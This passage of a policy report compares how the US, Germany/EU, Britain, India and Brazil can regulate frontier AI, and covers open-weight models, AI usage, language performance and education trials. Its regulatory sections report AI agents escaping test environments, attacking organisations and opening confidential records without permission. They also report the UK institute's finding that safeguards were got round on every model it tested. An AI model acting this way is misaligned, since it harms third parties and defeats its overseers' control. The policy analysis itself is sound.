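The main alternative to buying access is to download an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) estimated in December that the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Using its own index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

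How far an open model lags behind closed ones depends on which closed models it is judged to match. A reader discussing *How far behind are open models* estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, is about five months behind if it matches Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but eight to nine months behind if it matches Grok 4 or GPT-5-Pro. All these estimates leave out closed models that companies have not released, so the lag behind the most advanced models is longer.

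An open-weight model a few months old can do most of what a business or public agency needs. A user in São Paulo or Bengaluru can keep a copy permanently, train it further on local data and run it without sending that data to the developer. No foreign company can raise its price or switch it off. This puts a country without a frontier developer in a much stronger position than renting a closed model would.

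The user still needs hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, a venture investor. If each takes up four bits, the model fills 1.4 terabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model takes 18 chips, which requires three standard eight-chip servers. Renting those 24 H100s at the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised price of 92 rupees an hour each would cost about 1.6 million rupees a month, or $17,000. A large hospital group could afford that, but most schools and small firms could not and would have to use smaller, weaker models. A user in São Paulo may find it easiest to rent such servers from an American cloud provider, since American-owned data centres need no licence for new chips.

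People who download a model also have no say in how it was made. The developer has already chosen the training data, the languages to focus on and the requests to refuse. Further training can change some of this, as Maritaca AI showed with Portuguese, but it can't easily add knowledge or abilities that need a frontier developer's compute.

No developer has to release its next model openly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to pay for the next round of training, and giving a model away makes that revenue harder to earn. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies that have relied on American chips in other countries. If the November rule works as intended, Moonshot will find it harder to train a successor to Kimi on servers in Thailand, which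 will leave users in India and Brazil worse off.

Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Chinese developers also worry the American government will restrict or ban their open-weight models. A ban inside the United States would leave copies in Bengaluru working, but it could cut off customers who help pay for new versions. Without new versions, those copies would fall further behind the closed models.

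## Laws and regulators in the five countries

A country that buys its AI abroad can still set rules for the companies that sell it. How much those rules achieve depends on the country's regulatory preparedness, which means having a binding law, an agency responsible for it, staff who understand the technology, the power to test a model, and penalties large enough to matter to a rich company. A published strategy or an unfinished bill provides none of these.

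### What a count of laws misses

Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related laws passed in the United States between 2016 and 2025, 6 in Britain, 5 in Germany, 3 in Brazil and 1 in India. It also counts 5 in Russia and 1 in China. But China makes companies label AI-generated content and, according to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*, requires government security checks on generative AI services before launch. Chinese regulators issued these requirements as administrative rules, so a count of statutes does not include them.

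The count also misses the laws that matter most to frontier developers in the United States and Germany, because one is Californian and the other is European. The 25 American laws it includes cover the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove reported intimate images, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours. That act doesn't affect how anyone trains or tests a frontier model. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

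### The United States

Congress has passed no general AI law. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI directives in January 2025 and has since pushed for fewer rules. State legislatures, meanwhile, passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best known US state law aimed at frontier models. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. They must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns.

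SB 53 doesn't let California demand a model for testing, and its largest fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The law therefore relies mostly on publicity and on companies not wanting to be caught breaking their published promises.

In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considers too burdensome, and he made some federal funding conditional on states limiting such regulation. The order left states free to legislate on child safety, data centres and their own purchasing. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

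The US federal government still has some part in overseeing frontier models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was set up to test them under voluntary agreements with developers. In July 2026, S. Krishnan, the top official in India's IT ministry, said the United States had gone from being the loudest opponent of AI regulation to regulating access to certain frontier models (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026).

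Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A strong federal law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Companies will also play a large part in the debate. Stanford HAI finds that industry supplied 37% of witnesses at AI hearings in the current Congress, up from 13% in 2017–18, while universities' share fell from 26% to 15%.

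### Germany and the EU AI Act

Germany's main AI law is the EU AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. It bans a few practices, sets requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on uses, while the European Commission enforces the rules on models.

EU member states had to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, according to a government bill in the Bundestag. Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, took effect almost a year after that deadline, on 29 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

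Germany's main AI regulator is the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks. PCtipp's *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt die KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* reports that it now supervises AI in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, takes complaints, and will run a controlled environment where small companies can train and test new systems. The financial regulator BaFin covers AI in banking and insurance and can impose fines. As DATEV explains, BaFin's role is limited to financial activities. It oversees the software a bank uses to decide on loans, while the Bundesnetzagentur oversees the software the same bank uses to screen job applicants.

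Much of this work lies ahead because the requirements for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027, rather than August 2026 as originally planned. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, called on the government to give the Bundesnetzagentur enough staff and technical equipment to do the job from the start. The association has an interest in stricter testing, but its concern is reasonable because the agency has so many new duties.

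The rules for models are further along. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half the usual estimate for GPT-4, is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, document its safety tests and report serious incidents. India's Sarvam 105B used about a fourteenth of the threshold in pretraining, and Germany apparently has no notable model from 2025, so the companies with the most obligations are foreign.

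Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its revenue from the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million. Germany can't open such a case by itself, but it has a share in a much stronger regulator, because a company that ignores the Commission risks losing customers in 27 countries.

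### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI act, but its government tests frontier models. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not passed them. Existing regulators apply older laws to AI in their own fields, such as data protection, finance and online safety.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By 2025 it had more than a hundred technical staff. They test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, look for ways around its safeguards, and measure how well it works without supervision. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release, and by its own account had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. In a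 Hindustan Times opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Rudra Chaudhuri calls the institute probably the most capable of its kind in the world.

The institute depends on companies' cooperation. A developer can refuse access or grant it too late to be useful, and the institute can't delay a release or impose a fine. Companies have mostly cooperated because the tests find real problems and because they want good relations with the government. These incentives may be too weak for the powerful models that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept internal, since a company has less reason to seek outside approval for a model it doesn't plan to sell.

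The British Parliament could pass a law that binds Google DeepMind in London, whereas Germany, India and Brazil have no frontier laboratory to regulate.

### India

India's main document is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), issued by the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY). Companies do not have to follow the guidelines. They set out seven principles, which the ministry calls sutras, and make recommendations in six areas, from infrastructure to accountability. The Press Information Bureau (2025) presented "do no harm" as the core principle and described the framework as flexible.

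The guidelines also proposed three institutions. The ministry has set up two of them, a governance group to coordinate ministries and an expert committee to advise the group. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) dates the governance group to April 2026. The third, an AI Safety Institute, has not been set up. According to Chaudhuri, the ministry announced it in January 2025, and the post of director was advertised in May 2026. Ayush's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that in October an official of the IndiaAI Mission spoke of the institute's formal creation as still to come. In late November, NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* reported that the government was "considering" one.

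India therefore has no public body dedicated to testing the models its people use. The IndiaAI Mission funds 13 research projects on safe AI, but Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, told Ayush that the country had not yet produced an AI safety benchmark. This is a practical problem because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Marathi, and a laboratory in London or San Francisco has less reason than an Indian one to check.

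A binding law is probably more than a year away. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reports that in October the IT minister promised a consultation paper for November. On 24 November officials told NDTV that the paper was still being vetted internally. It must then go to other ministries and the public before anyone drafts a law. The government would rather fill gaps in existing laws than create a separate system for AI.

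Indian lawyers and policy experts disagree about this approach. N. S. Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that the delay leaves gaps in criminal law and privacy, and that rules for online platforms can't cover everyone who uses AI. Kazim Rizvi, who directs a think tank, prefers to let each sector's regulator respond to the problems it sees. The securities regulator, for example, now makes investment advisers tell clients how far they rely on AI, and holds them responsible for the decision. Rizvi's approach suits industries that a regulator already knows, but no Indian regulator specializes in frontier models.

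India's nearest equivalent to an AI regulator is CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency. In November it published 107 pages of standards for auditing AI systems. Under the standards, systems are sorted into four levels of risk, and companies should report AI-related breaches within six hours. According to Mint, the standards bind only the auditors that CERT-In has approved, so they affect a developer only when one of those auditors examines its systems.

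### Brazil

Of the two emerging economies, Brazil has the more detailed proposal, but it has no general AI law in force. The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. Like the EU AI Act, the bill sorts systems by risk. Gazeta's *Senado aprova regras para uso da inteligência artificial* lists high-risk systems, including those for hiring, school admissions, medical diagnosis, water and power networks, criminal investigation and self-driving cars. The bill would ban systems that facilitate the sexual abuse of children, and would stop public bodies from using illegitimate or disproportionate social scores to decide who gets services.

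Brazil's AI bill would require companies to assess the effects of some high-risk systems before using them, and might require them to show how a system reached a decision, according to Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026). The bill also provides for a supervising authority and fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation. Senators took social media platforms' recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list as part of a deal to pass the bill.

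The copyright rules in Brazil's AI bill go further than most. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) explains that developers would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works they used and pay the owners. Universities, museums and libraries could still analyse these works for non-commercial research. The rules would give Brazilian writers and newspapers some of the bargaining power that people who supply training data usually lack.

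The bill has made little progress since it reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. In May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, expected the committee's report on 9 June (TNOnline, *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*). On that day he postponed the vote to seek a deal with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July the vote had slipped until after the autumn elections, and Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes the result as legal limbo. On 5 November the committee was still waiting for the opinion of its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro.

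Any change by the Chamber sends the bill back to the Senate. Most of its rules would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, companies would have had until December 2028 to comply with them. Ribeiro acknowledges that ordinary legislation can't keep up with AI and wants rules that regulators can update often, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026).

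### Powers over a frontier developer

| Country | Binding law aimed at frontier models | Who tests or supervises them | Power to demand a model for testing | Largest fine under that law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State laws such as California's SB 53 | Federal centre, by agreement; California receives reports | Not under SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| Germany | EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, held by the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
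| United Kingdom | None | AI Security Institute, by agreement | No | None |
| India | None | No dedicated body | No | None |
| Brazil | None; bill in the Chamber | No dedicated body | No | None; 50 million reais proposed |

### Two readiness indices

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, one of the best-known rankings of countries' preparedness for AI, scores 174 economies from 0 to 1. It averages four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The regulation part measures how well a country's legal framework adapts to digital business and how effective its government is in general.

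Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. The 2024 edition scored 188 governments from 0 to 100 on 40 indicators in three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The government group includes whether a country has an AI strategy, a data protection law and good online public services. Oxford Insights redesigned the index for 2025, so later scores are not comparable with these.

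| Country | Income per head, 2025 (US$) | IMF index, 2023 | Oxford Insights index, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 88,810 | 0.77 | 87 |
| Germany | 60,200 | 0.75 | 77 |
| United Kingdom | 54,550 | 0.73 | 79 |
| China | 14,230 | 0.64 | 72 |
| Brazil | 10,550 | 0.50 | 66 |
| India | 2,760 | 0.49 | 63 |

The IMF index puts the six countries in the same order as income per head. If the scores were unrelated to income, the two orders would match by chance once in 720 times. The Oxford Insights index differs only in placing Britain above Germany. Six countries are too few to establish a link between the scores and income, but the indicators used support one, since rich countries tend to have better internet access, longer schooling and more effective administration.

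Neither index helps much in judging whether a state could supervise a frontier developer. The IMF's scores date from 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, and the kind of testing that Britain's institute does counts for almost nothing in them. India scores nearly the same as Brazil, although India has voluntary guidelines and Brazil has a detailed bill. Published strategies are also weak evidence. Stanford HAI, which uses Oxford Insights' data on them, says they show what governments intend, not how well they have carried it out.

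The indices measure some of what regulators need. A government that can't run its courts or pay its inspectors won't enforce an AI law either, and internet access affects how many people an AI service can reach. But the indices are better measures of how easily a country could adopt ordinary AI than of how well it could control advanced AI.

### The Commission's case against Anthropic and OpenAI

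The European Union has little of the world's compute and is not home to the leading American or Chinese developers. Its first big case, a planned investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, will test whether its large market can make up for that. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment and left the model with real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

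The Commission sent both companies requests for information and received their replies on 24 November. It wants to know how many incidents took place, which ones affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the Commission confirms only that it sent requests and is assessing the answers.

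The main legal dispute is about whether the Act applies. It exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and these incidents happened during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires developers of high-risk general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use.

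If the companies win on this point, European law will have much less force over models that companies don't sell. The Commission could still punish a company for a dangerous product, but might have to wait for an accident before asking about an internal model. California's rule on internal use would then matter more, despite its small fines.

Even if the Commission wins, a company could delay its products in Europe or withdraw them. Bloomberg notes that the case could also worsen relations with the United States, since Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. But the Commission has already made two American companies answer detailed questions about their internal tests, and it did so without owning a frontier laboratory or going through the US government.

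### Could India or Brazil do the same?

In October 2026 CERT-In announced a similar incident in India, in which AI agents had reached organisations' live systems and opened records with personal and confidential information. The Indian Express's *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* reports that none of the organisations had noticed. CERT-In knew only because the developers chose to tell it. Its advisory did not name the developers or the victims, but the same newspaper later identified the agents as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

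CERT-In responded by advising developers to isolate test environments, block connections with technical controls rather than instructions to the model, and give an independent person the power to stop an agent. This advice is sensible, but developers can ignore it. In November the agency got access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic has restricted to selected users, to look for flaws in software. The agency is keeping the tests small because the model runs on servers the agency doesn't control, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. India's access depends on the goodwill of Anthropic, whose agents had entered Indian firms' systems without permission.

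India has enough users to interest any AI company, so its main problem is that it lacks an AI law and the staff to enforce one. It tried to use its position in March 2024, when the IT ministry told large platforms to get government permission before releasing undertested models in India. The ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks, after start-ups and investors protested. A clear, narrow law, such as one that applied only above a high compute threshold, would be easier to defend because it would not affect Indian start-ups.

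Brazil has not needed new laws or its own frontier AI developer to make foreign technology companies comply. Its data protection authority stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts in July 2024 and lifted the ban only after Meta agreed to tell users and let them opt out. Later that year the Supreme Court blocked the social network X for more than five weeks, until the company paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. Newspaper publishers are now suing Meta in São Paulo, also under existing law, over its use of their content.

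Blocking a general-purpose model would be more disruptive than blocking a social network, because hospitals, banks and software firms may have built their own services on it. Fines are less drastic, but the bill caps them at about $9 million, less than a fiftieth of what the EU could fine Anthropic. The Senate's text also includes the power to suspend a system, which would be a stronger threat if the supervising authority had staff who could judge when to use it.

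Brazil is also more exposed to American pressure than the EU. Its companies now need American licences for advanced chips, and its government believes that new American tariffs are meant to protect large technology companies, according to a headline in Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator da regulação econômica das big techs apresenta novo texto*. The article describes a separate bill that would let Brazil's competition authority impose special obligations on digital companies with more than 50 billion reais in worldwide revenue, or 5 billion in Brazil. Anthropic passed the worldwide threshold in the first half of 2026, but the authority would also have to show that a company controls access to a market and faces little competition. Party leaders expect the vote on that bill to slip to 2027 as well.

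## Who uses AI, how well it serves them and who gains

India and Brazil have little compute and weak legal powers over frontier developers, but a great many people there use AI. How much the two countries gain depends on the number of users, how well the models work in their languages, whether people learn or earn more with them, and where the profits go.

### The share of people who use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) has the widest comparison between countries, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the table, the second-quarter figures for the United States and Germany come from Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*, and those for Brazil come from Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. The last column assumes that two-thirds of each country's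 people are aged 15 to 64.

| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Approximate users, first quarter of 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 42.2% | Gap | 19 |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 71 |
| Germany | 26.5% | 31.1% | 32.3% | 17 |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 27 |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% | Gap | 168 |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% | Gap | 154 |

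India has more than twice as many AI users as the United States, although Indians are only a little over half as likely as Americans to use AI. Brazil has more users than Britain or Germany. The United States ranks 21st by rate of use, far behind the United Arab Emirates, where 73% of working-age people used AI in the second quarter. A country's rate of use evidently has little to do with whether it builds AI models.

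Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) describes AI use in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, as about double that in the Global South. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) gives rates of 28.8% and 16.2% for the second quarter of 2026, a slightly lower ratio of 1.8 to 1 that is much the same as a year earlier. Microsoft calls the divide widening because the gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points over that time. When two groups grow at similar rates, the group that starts higher adds more points. In relative terms, use grew faster in India (24%) and Brazil (22%) than in Britain, Germany or the United States (16–19%) between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

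Much of the gap comes from internet access, which 90% of people in the North have and 66% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter rates of use by these figures gives rates of about 31% and 23% among people who are online, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. This calculation is rough, partly because Microsoft already uses internet access to adjust its estimates. Microsoft also finds that people use AI less in countries where most speak a low-resource language (one with little digital text), even after adjusting for income and internet access.

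### What Microsoft can't see

The estimates start from Microsoft's records, which come chiefly from Windows computers and products such as Bing and Copilot and cover Apple devices only partly, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. Most Indians and Brazilians go online with Android phones, so the figures for both countries depend heavily on how Microsoft corrects for devices missing from its records.

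Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe* points out that a single visit to any of 19 AI tools counts as use, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts as much as a programmer who works with one all day. The figure for China is especially doubtful. Official Chinese statistics put use much higher, and ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft will soon count more services, which should raise China's rate.

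Figures for the poorest countries are even less reliable. Twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Sierra Leone, have exactly the same rate in all three periods of Microsoft's first-quarter data, so these can't be separate national measurements.

Brazil has official figures to compare with Microsoft's. Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026) reports that 32% of Brazilian internet users said they had used generative AI in 2025, and that 17.5% of companies had used AI. Roughly 85% of Brazilians are online, so about 27% of the population would have used generative AI that year, compared with Microsoft's figure of 17.1% for the second half of the year. The results should differ somewhat because the survey covered a longer period and relied on people's memories, but Microsoft may well be missing many Brazilian users.

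### Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic publishes an index of how intensively each country uses its model Claude:

$$\text{AI Usage Index} = \frac{\text{country's share of Claude use}}{\text{country's share of the world's working-age population}}$$

A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its population. In June 2026 Australia had the highest score, 6.4, and Brazil scored 0.96, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. India scored 0.27 in the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* and 0.28 in March 2026, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026).

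Yet India is Claude's second-largest market, after the United States. The Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam puts India's share of worldwide Claude use at 7.12% in May 2026. India has about 18% of the world's working-age people, so that share would give it a score of about 0.4, and use per person may have risen since March.

The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) reports that three states and Delhi account for more than half of Claude use in India, and that software work makes up 45% of tasks. Those states include the technology centres of Bengaluru, Chennai and Mumbai. Anthropic finds that differences in income per person explain much of the variation in use between countries. But Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the Indian figures overstate the software industry's share of the country's AI use.

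ChatGPT has a broader user base. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that it had 100 million weekly users in India, about a tenth of the country's working-age people. That is reasonably consistent with Microsoft's 17.6%, since many people use AI less than once a week or use another product. OpenAI had given Indians a year's free access to its cheapest paid plan, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would pay.

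Microsoft research on people who already use AI at work gives a more flattering picture of India and Brazil. Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026) reports that 32% of Indian respondents were advanced users, who run AI agents through tasks with several steps. This was twice the average and the highest share of any country surveyed. Neves (2026), in *Brasil supera EUA, Japão e Índia no uso avançado de inteligência artificial*, puts Brazil at 27% and the ten-country average at 16%, but the headline places Brazil ahead of India. The two articles contradict each other on India if they use the same measure. A country can also have a high share of advanced users among people who use AI at work while few of its people use AI overall.

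People in poorer countries also use AI for different things. In Copilot conversations, help with schoolwork is about 32% more common in the South than the world average, and teaching oneself new skills is 29% more common, according to Blu Radio. People in the North ask more often for advice and shopping research. The South's greater use of AI for learning would help poorer countries if the models taught well, but records of conversations don't show whether users learned anything. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that people get better results the longer they have used Claude, which may favour countries that started early.

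### Hindi and Portuguese against English

The usual test of a model's general knowledge is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Professional translators have put it into 14 other languages, including Hindi and Brazilian Portuguese. A developer gives the model the same questions in each language and compares the share it answers correctly, which would be 25% if it guessed at random.

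By this measure, the gap has nearly closed for large languages. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored about 92% in English, 90% in Portuguese and 88% in Hindi. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored about 91% in Portuguese and 90% in Hindi, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). But GPT-5 scored only about 81% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers but much less text online.

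AI models have improved quickly in Japanese. Microsoft reports that in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% on MMLU in English and 50% in Japanese. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. AI use in Japan grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft thinks the models' better Japanese was one reason.

A translated test measures a model's language skill better than its local knowledge. In *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues found that 28% of questions in the MMLU test require knowledge of a particular culture, and 85% of those that require geographical knowledge are about North America or Europe. A model can therefore do very well on a Hindi translation by knowing American history and explaining it in Hindi.

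Tests written in India are harder for the models. *MILU* (Verma et al., 2024) collected questions from Indian examinations in 11 languages. GPT-4o, the best model tested, averaged 72%, and models generally did worse on Indian law and culture than on science. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a newer test with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, on subjects such as food, religion, law and everyday life. Indian experts wrote the questions and listed the points a good answer should contain, and another model marks the answers against those lists. GPT-5 scored about 35%.

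The test is hard by design because OpenAI kept only questions that its strongest models at the time had mostly failed. GPT-5's result therefore doesn't mean that it gets two-thirds of ordinary Indian questions wrong, and the selection may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage compared with its competitors'. The test is useful mainly for checking whether later models improve.

Cost used to be another problem. Companies charge for AI by the token, and older models split Hindi into many more tokens than English. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) cites a short greeting that took 27 tokens in English and 90 in Hindi. With GPT-4o's new system for splitting text, the same greeting took 24 tokens in English and 31 in Hindi, so the extra cost of Hindi fell from 233% to 29%. Portuguese had never cost much more than English.

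### Whose values the answers resemble

A model can write fluent Portuguese and still give the answers an American would. To test for this, researchers compare a model's answers with those of people in national surveys. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, began with ten questions from large international surveys of people's values, including how happy people are, whether they trust others, how important God is in their lives and whether abortion can be justified.

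The researchers used a standard statistical method to reduce each country's ten average answers to two numbers. One runs from traditional to secular values, the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Each country then becomes a point on a map. Next they put the same ten questions to a model, told it to answer as an average human being, repeated this with differently worded instructions, and placed the model's average answers on the same map. The distance between a model *m* and a country *c* is

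$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

A model at (2, 1) would be a distance of 5 from a country at (−1, −3). A shorter distance means that the model's answers are more like those of the country's people.

All five OpenAI models in the study, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models to answer as somebody born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4 and its successors, this brought the answers closer to the survey responses in 71–81% of countries. In the rest it didn't help or made the match worse, and users have to know to ask for it.

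Better language skills don't reliably bring a model closer to local opinion. In *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale compared models with survey data in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better as their language skills improved, but successive OpenAI models did not. So newer models have narrowed the gap in knowledge much more clearly than the gap in values, although the newest models in both studies are much older than those of late 2026.

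How closely a model should match national opinion is also debatable. On questions such as homosexuality, a model that repeated the majority view in some countries would serve part of the population badly. Answers to ten survey questions also may not predict how a model drafts a letter to a landlord or advises someone on a family dispute. The tests do show that models' default answers aren't neutral, and that developers in a few countries set them.

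### Trials in classrooms and small firms

The best evidence of benefit comes from randomised trials, in which researchers give a tool to people chosen by lottery and compare them with people who did not get it. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and Google DeepMind equates it to more than a year of typical progress in the country.

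This is a large effect for an eight-week programme, in a country where Microsoft estimates that only about a tenth of working-age people use AI. But pupils who were already strong gained most, so the tutor raised the average while widening the gap within classrooms. Google published this result about its own product, and the programme was too short to show whether the gains last.

India and Brazil have comparable trials, but of older technology. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, studied 619 pupils in Delhi, some of whom won free places at after-school centres that used a program called Mindspark. After four and a half months, the winners were ahead by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi. Weak and strong pupils gained about equally. Mindspark tests each child and chooses exercises at the right level, while a pupil with a chatbot often has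 to know what to ask. That may be why weaker pupils did better with Mindspark, though the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

*Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2021) reports a trial of software that marks practice essays for Brazil's national university entrance exam. In 178 public schools in the state of Espírito Santo, the software raised essay scores by about 0.09 standard deviations, a modest gain, and adding human markers made no clear difference. A Brazilian company, Letrus, built the software for this one exam, so useful AI tools don't always have to come from frontier developers.

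AI can also benefit adults unequally. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) gave some Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to revenue and profits. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did 15–20% better with it, while struggling owners did about 8–10% worse. The researchers suggest that struggling owners asked about harder problems, where generic advice was less useful.

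The Kenyan trial and the evidence from Sierra Leone suggest that giving everyone the same chatbot can increase inequality within a poor country, even when it is beneficial overall. A government could reduce this risk by paying for teachers, training or tools that adapt to weaker users, which cost little compared with a frontier model.

### How economists expect the gains to divide

Economists use models to estimate what AI will do to a whole economy over ten years, because no trial can measure it. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) calculates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. It estimates that AI would affect 4.6% of American tasks within a decade and cut their cost by about 14.4%, for a total productivity gain of about 0.66%.

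Acemoglu's inputs predate today's AI agents, so the result is probably much too low. The formula is still useful for comparing countries. If the saving per task were the same everywhere, a country with half as many suitable tasks would gain half as much.

The IMF's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or sell goods in the street. These figures count all jobs exposed to AI, whether it helps or harms the workers. The researchers expect AI to help workers in about half of the exposed jobs in rich countries and to replace some of what workers do in the other half. Rich countries may therefore gain more income but also lose more jobs than poorer ones.

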